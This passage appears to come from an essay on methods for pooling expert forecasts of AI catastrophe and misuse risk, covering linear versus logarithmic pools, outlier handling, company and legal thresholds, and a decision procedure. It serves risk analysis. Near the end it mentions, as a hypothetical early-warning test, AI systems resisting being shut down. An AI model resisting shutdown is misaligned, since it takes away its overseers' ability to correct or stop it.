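The most explicit current method, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), is close to a linear pool. It breaks a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the resulting damage. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range, then discuss and revise their answers. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws values for every part of the model from that expert's answers. The result is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' whole distributions.

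Taking all the values from one expert at a time preserves the links between her answers. Bates's essay on AI risk lost these links by mixing different respondents' answers at random.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, estimating how AI would change ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. With equal weights, each of these two experts contributes a ninth of the final distribution.

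The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average. The rank correlation averaged 0.38, but for one expert it was only 0.08, so her stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to her distance from the others. A facilitator could use a check like this to find confident outliers before pooling.

The linear pool is also more vulnerable to outliers when experts estimate damage in dollars than when they estimate probabilities. One of nine experts can move a pooled probability by at most 11 percentage points, but can move a pooled damage estimate much further because damage has no upper limit. If eight experts expect $1 billion of damage and the ninth expects $100 billion, the average is $12 billion. Barrett and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as damage and the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

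To cover more scenarios, the same group used a language model to play five cybersecurity experts and took the arithmetic mean of the five answers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. They also disagreed with one another less than people did, so a simulated panel may contain no outlier simply because one model wrote all the answers. *Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 study of language models as panelists, cites earlier work in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were higher.

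Work on biological misuse is at an earlier stage. Murray and colleagues cite estimates of how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. They expect their method to work for biology too, but note that few people may be experts in both biology and AI. A smaller panel gives each outlier more weight. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably understates total risk when losses have a long tail, and advise modelling tail risks separately.

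Laws and official codes give little guidance on how to combine judgments. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating and modelling systemic risk but does not define them. California's SB 53, which concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also leave the details of assessment largely undefined. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists how to combine test results, incident records and expert judgment as an open problem.

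Company frameworks mostly avoid probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) surveys cyber thresholds and quotes the framework versions in force around January 2026. Most companies describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets or giving "meaningful uplift" to an unskilled attacker. Meta starts from harmful outcomes and works back to the capabilities behind them. Magic, an AI coding company, comes closest to a number with a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws, but it doesn't say how large a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure is.

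| Assessment or framework | How it combines expert judgments |
|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, human experts | Equally weighted linear pool of distributions |
| Murray and colleagues, simulated experts | Arithmetic mean |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median |
| EU Code of Practice | "State of the art" methods, undefined |
| California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments | Method largely undefined |
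| Cyber thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | The quoted thresholds give no rule |

A capability threshold still requires someone to settle disagreements. If three assessors think a model gives meaningful uplift and two do not, the company needs a rule for reaching a decision, even if it is only a majority vote. Leaving the rule unspecified would be a more serious problem with numerical thresholds. Suppose a law prohibited any system with more than a 2% risk of catastrophe but did not specify a pooling rule. If the tenth member's forecast were one in a million, a developer could report either 2.29% or 0.47% from the same ten forecasts, and the system would be prohibited only under the first figure.

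### A procedure

The staff should fix the rule before they see any forecasts. Otherwise, an official who wants to save the $2 billion can choose any of the five rules under which that panel's forecasts don't justify buying, and one who wants to spend it can choose the linear pool. The written plan should also define the event and the period, list the panel's members and their weights, explain how to treat answers of 0, and state the break-even point.

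Tammet and colleagues suggest first considering what the numbers represent and how their sources are related. For most decisions about AI catastrophe, the linear pool is the better starting point, because many forecasters reason from rival theories and the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The logarithmic pool is easier to justify when panel members are well calibrated and share most of their evidence. With either rule, policymakers should specify what would justify reducing a member's weight, such as an inability to give reasons that others can examine. Nuclear regulators' guidance on earthquakes lets the person running the panel make this judgment, and writing down the grounds in advance makes it harder to abuse.

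After collecting the forecasts, the staff should ask the outliers at both ends for their reasons and show them what their numbers imply. The analyst of war deaths tried this on another researcher's much higher estimate of extinction risk. For that estimate to be right, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would need roughly a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. The researcher agreed that this seemed high and suggested that the original figure might be about ten times too large.

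Low outliers should be asked the same questions, especially if the panel uses a logarithmic pool. The tenth member, who says one in a million, may have assumed that her argument is sound when she calculated the risk. If she allows a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and would accept the other members' average of 2.5% in that case, her forecast rises to about 0.025%. This raises the logarithmic pool from 0.47% to 0.82% and barely changes the linear pool.

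The staff should also ask each outlier which events in the next year or two would change her estimate, and by how much. Karger and colleagues recommend early-warning questions that are closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another, so that each adds something new. A forecaster who puts the risk at 90% might name a test of whether AI systems resist being shut down, and one who puts it near zero might name a type of accident she considers impossible. If an outlier can't name any event that would change her estimate, the staff should tell readers that too.

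The published result should include every forecast, without names if necessary, and the reasons for the extreme ones. It should give the pooled figure under the chosen rule and under at least the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median. Sevilla also recommends reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasters. Officials should use the alternative figures to check how much the decision depends on the rule, not to choose a different rule after seeing the results.

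If all the rules give estimates on the same side of the break-even point, the official can act without deciding which rule is right. If they don't, she should find out more before committing the money, provided there is time. Suppose the tenth member's estimate is one in a million and the official thinks the linear and logarithmic pools are equally likely to be right. Without more information, she would not buy the safeguard. An inquiry that settled the matter would have an even chance of showing that she should buy it, for a net gain of $290 million. The inquiry is worth up to $145 million, far more than it would cost to interview ten forecasters again and check their evidence. If the decision can't wait, she should follow the rule the staff wrote down at the start and set a date to ask the panel again.
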